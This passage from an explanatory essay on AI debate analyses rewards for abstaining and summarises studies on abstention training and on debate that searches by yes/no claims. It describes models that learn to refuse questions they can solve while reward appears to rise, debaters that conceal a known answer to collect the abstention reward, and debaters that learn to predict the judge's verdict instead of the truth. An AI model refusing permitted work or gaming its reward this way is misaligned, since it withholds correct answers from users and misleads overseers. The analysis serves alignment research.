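Raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.3 loses 20 correct answers without preventing any wrong ones, because the debater compares *s* with the chance of being accepted, not the chance of being right. The best value of *s* also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, 0.4 is the best value in the table. If undoing an innocent change is quick and a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm, 0.2 is better.

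The rule doesn't suit pick-one verdicts. Two debaters with equally bad answers each win half the time, so they will keep guessing unless *s* is above ½. But two debaters who both know that change 217 is the cause also each win half the time, so if *s* is above ½, either could do better by claiming ignorance. Under either kind of verdict, the reward also reduces what a debater loses by withholding the answer, since a debater that conceals change 217 can say it found nothing and collect *s*.

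### How do models respond to a reward for abstaining?

Researchers have trained models to abstain by scoring them with answer keys instead of judges, so their results show the effect of *s* when the verdicts are accurate. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 corresponds to *s* = 0.5 and λ = 10 to *s* = 0.91.

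Telling models about the penalty had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models of penalties of up to 100 points, but the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Training worked better. On harder competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with λ = 0 got about 89% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1 it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, losing about one correct answer for every five wrong ones avoided. With λ = 10 it got only 2.75% wrong, but it abstained on 34% and got about 63% right. Raising λ from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven correct answers for each wrong one avoided.

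The same reward can affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table converts their rewards for abstaining to the equivalent *s*.

| Abstention reward | Equivalent *s* | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
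|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At *s* = 0.65, Qwen gave far fewer wrong answers, while Granite stopped answering altogether. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

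Only 0.03% of Granite's initial responses to open-ended mathematics problems were "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model never abstained, and got 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, by randomly replacing 30% of the answers in its training examples with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. Its share of correct answers was 31 percentage points lower than with reinforcement learning alone, and its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower.

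### When "no answer found" takes over

A model can also learn to abstain before it has learned to solve the problems. Suppose it answers a question four times, with three wrong answers that earn 0 and one "no answer found" that earns *s*. If training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the abstention gets an advantage of about +1.73 whether *s* is 0.3 or 0.01, so a tiny reward for abstaining has the same effect as a large one. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups of answers like this dominate what a model learns about abstaining early in training, and describes an "abstention trap" in which the model gives up before exploring correct answers. A debater that rarely names change 217 could therefore stop making the few attempts it might have learned from.

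He, He and colleagues (2026) skip the division in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, so the size of the reward still has an effect. They trained a single model to follow an accuracy target given in its instructions. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about 9 points short of the highest target.

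*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how abstention can spread to questions a model can solve. If answering everything loses points on average and the model's decisions about different questions are linked, training can push it toward refusing everything. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, but this penalty weakens as answers become rare. In one experiment, it took at most ten training steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering questions it could still solve. Because refusing scores zero, which is better than a negative score, the average reward rises during such a collapse and looks like progress.

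They recommend making the model always answer and state its confidence, and applying a confidence threshold only when people use the model. The score for confidence is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A debater that wrongly blames change 90 scores 0.99 if it states 10% confidence and 0.19 if it states 90%. Training also rewards correct answers, which encourages the model to keep looking for them. In the experiments, this raised the number of questions answered, accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates. In a debate, though, the judge's verdict would have to determine *Y*, so the model would learn to predict whether the judge will accept its answer instead of whether the answer is correct.

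The reward for abstaining could also vary by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) initially sets it to 1 minus an earlier version's estimated chance of getting that question right, then adjusts it during training to prevent collapse. If the estimated chance is 10%, the reward starts at 0.9. This discourages guessing on hard questions, but a debater that can't tell when it has found change 217 would have little reason to name it.

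### Bringing in more proposals

A more direct remedy for search failure is to collect more answers before the debate starts. The developers could sample the model 50 times, run diagnostic tools, or ask other models or the engineers for suggestions. If change 217 is among the answers they collect, a debater can defend it and the judge can reward it.

Each new source of answers helps only if it proposes a correct answer when the others don't, and other models often fail on the same questions. Tools and people may help more because they can fail for different reasons. A program that lists every setting used by the failing component could find change 217 even though no model proposed it.

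Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, using λ = 1, and asked it again whenever it said "I don't know". This raised accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. The gain on mathematics problems was smaller. They also passed puzzles through a series of models, starting with the most cautious, until one answered. This reached 88.1% accuracy with 2.2 attempts on average. In both cases, training with an answer key had taught the models when to abstain. A debater that has learned only from a fallible judge may confidently give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and so not be asked again.

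More proposals also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it will accept at least one of two wrong answers in about 10% of cases, and at least one of 20 in 64%. In a knockout tournament with 16 proposals, change 217 has to win four debates. If it wins each with probability 0.8, it wins the tournament only 41% of the time. To match a single debate between two proposals, the larger pool would have to be about twice as likely to contain the correct answer.

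An answer suggested to a debater may help with the current outage without making the model better at finding answers. If an engineer suggests change 217 and a debater wins with it, training mainly reinforces choosing and defending that suggestion. To make the model better at finding answers itself, developers would also have to train it to reach the answer without the suggestion.

### Searching by yes/no claims

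The debaters and the judge could also search for the cause together by settling a series of narrower questions. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of attempts to break complex questions into easier ones that a language model could answer honestly.

The first debate might be about whether the cause was among changes 1 to 200. One debater argues yes and the other no, so one of them is always right if there is a single cause. A correct verdict leaves changes 201 to 400, and eight more debates each cut the remaining range roughly in half until only change 217 is left. Nobody has to suspect change 217 at the start, but the debaters do need evidence about each group, such as whether the service works without the later changes. The engineers wouldn't need a debate if a test always settled this, but if the failure comes and goes, the debaters can argue about what an hour without errors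 proves.

In the recursive debates that Buhl and colleagues describe, the debaters also narrow down to sub-problems, but the judge rules only on the last one. Here the judge must rule nine times, because each verdict determines the next question. One wrong verdict is enough to miss the cause. For example, if the judge wrongly places it among changes 1 to 200, all later debates are about changes that didn't cause the failure. The engineers may discover the mistake when they undo the last remaining change and the failure continues, but they won't know which verdict was wrong.

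If each verdict is independently right 90% of the time, all nine are right only 39% of the time. At 99%, all nine are right 91% of the time. Holding each debate three times and taking the majority verdict would raise the 39% to 77%, but would require 27 debates. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the same log entry misleads the judge each time, repetition doesn't help.

The narrower questions also have to be easier than the original one. According to a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, debate usually needs a breakdown of the question in which a person can check the answer to every smallest part and check that the larger answers follow from the smaller ones. The debaters also have to be able to find this breakdown. Halving a numbered list makes the breakdown easy to find but doesn't make the parts easy to check. If the only convincing evidence that changes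 1 to 200 didn't cause the outage is an explanation of how change 217 did, the debaters have to solve the whole problem to settle the first claim.

Some questions don't divide cleanly. If changes 150 and 217 caused the outage only in combination, undoing either half of the list would fix the service. Both halves would appear to contain the cause, and a judge who chose either one would discard one of the two changes the engineers need to find.
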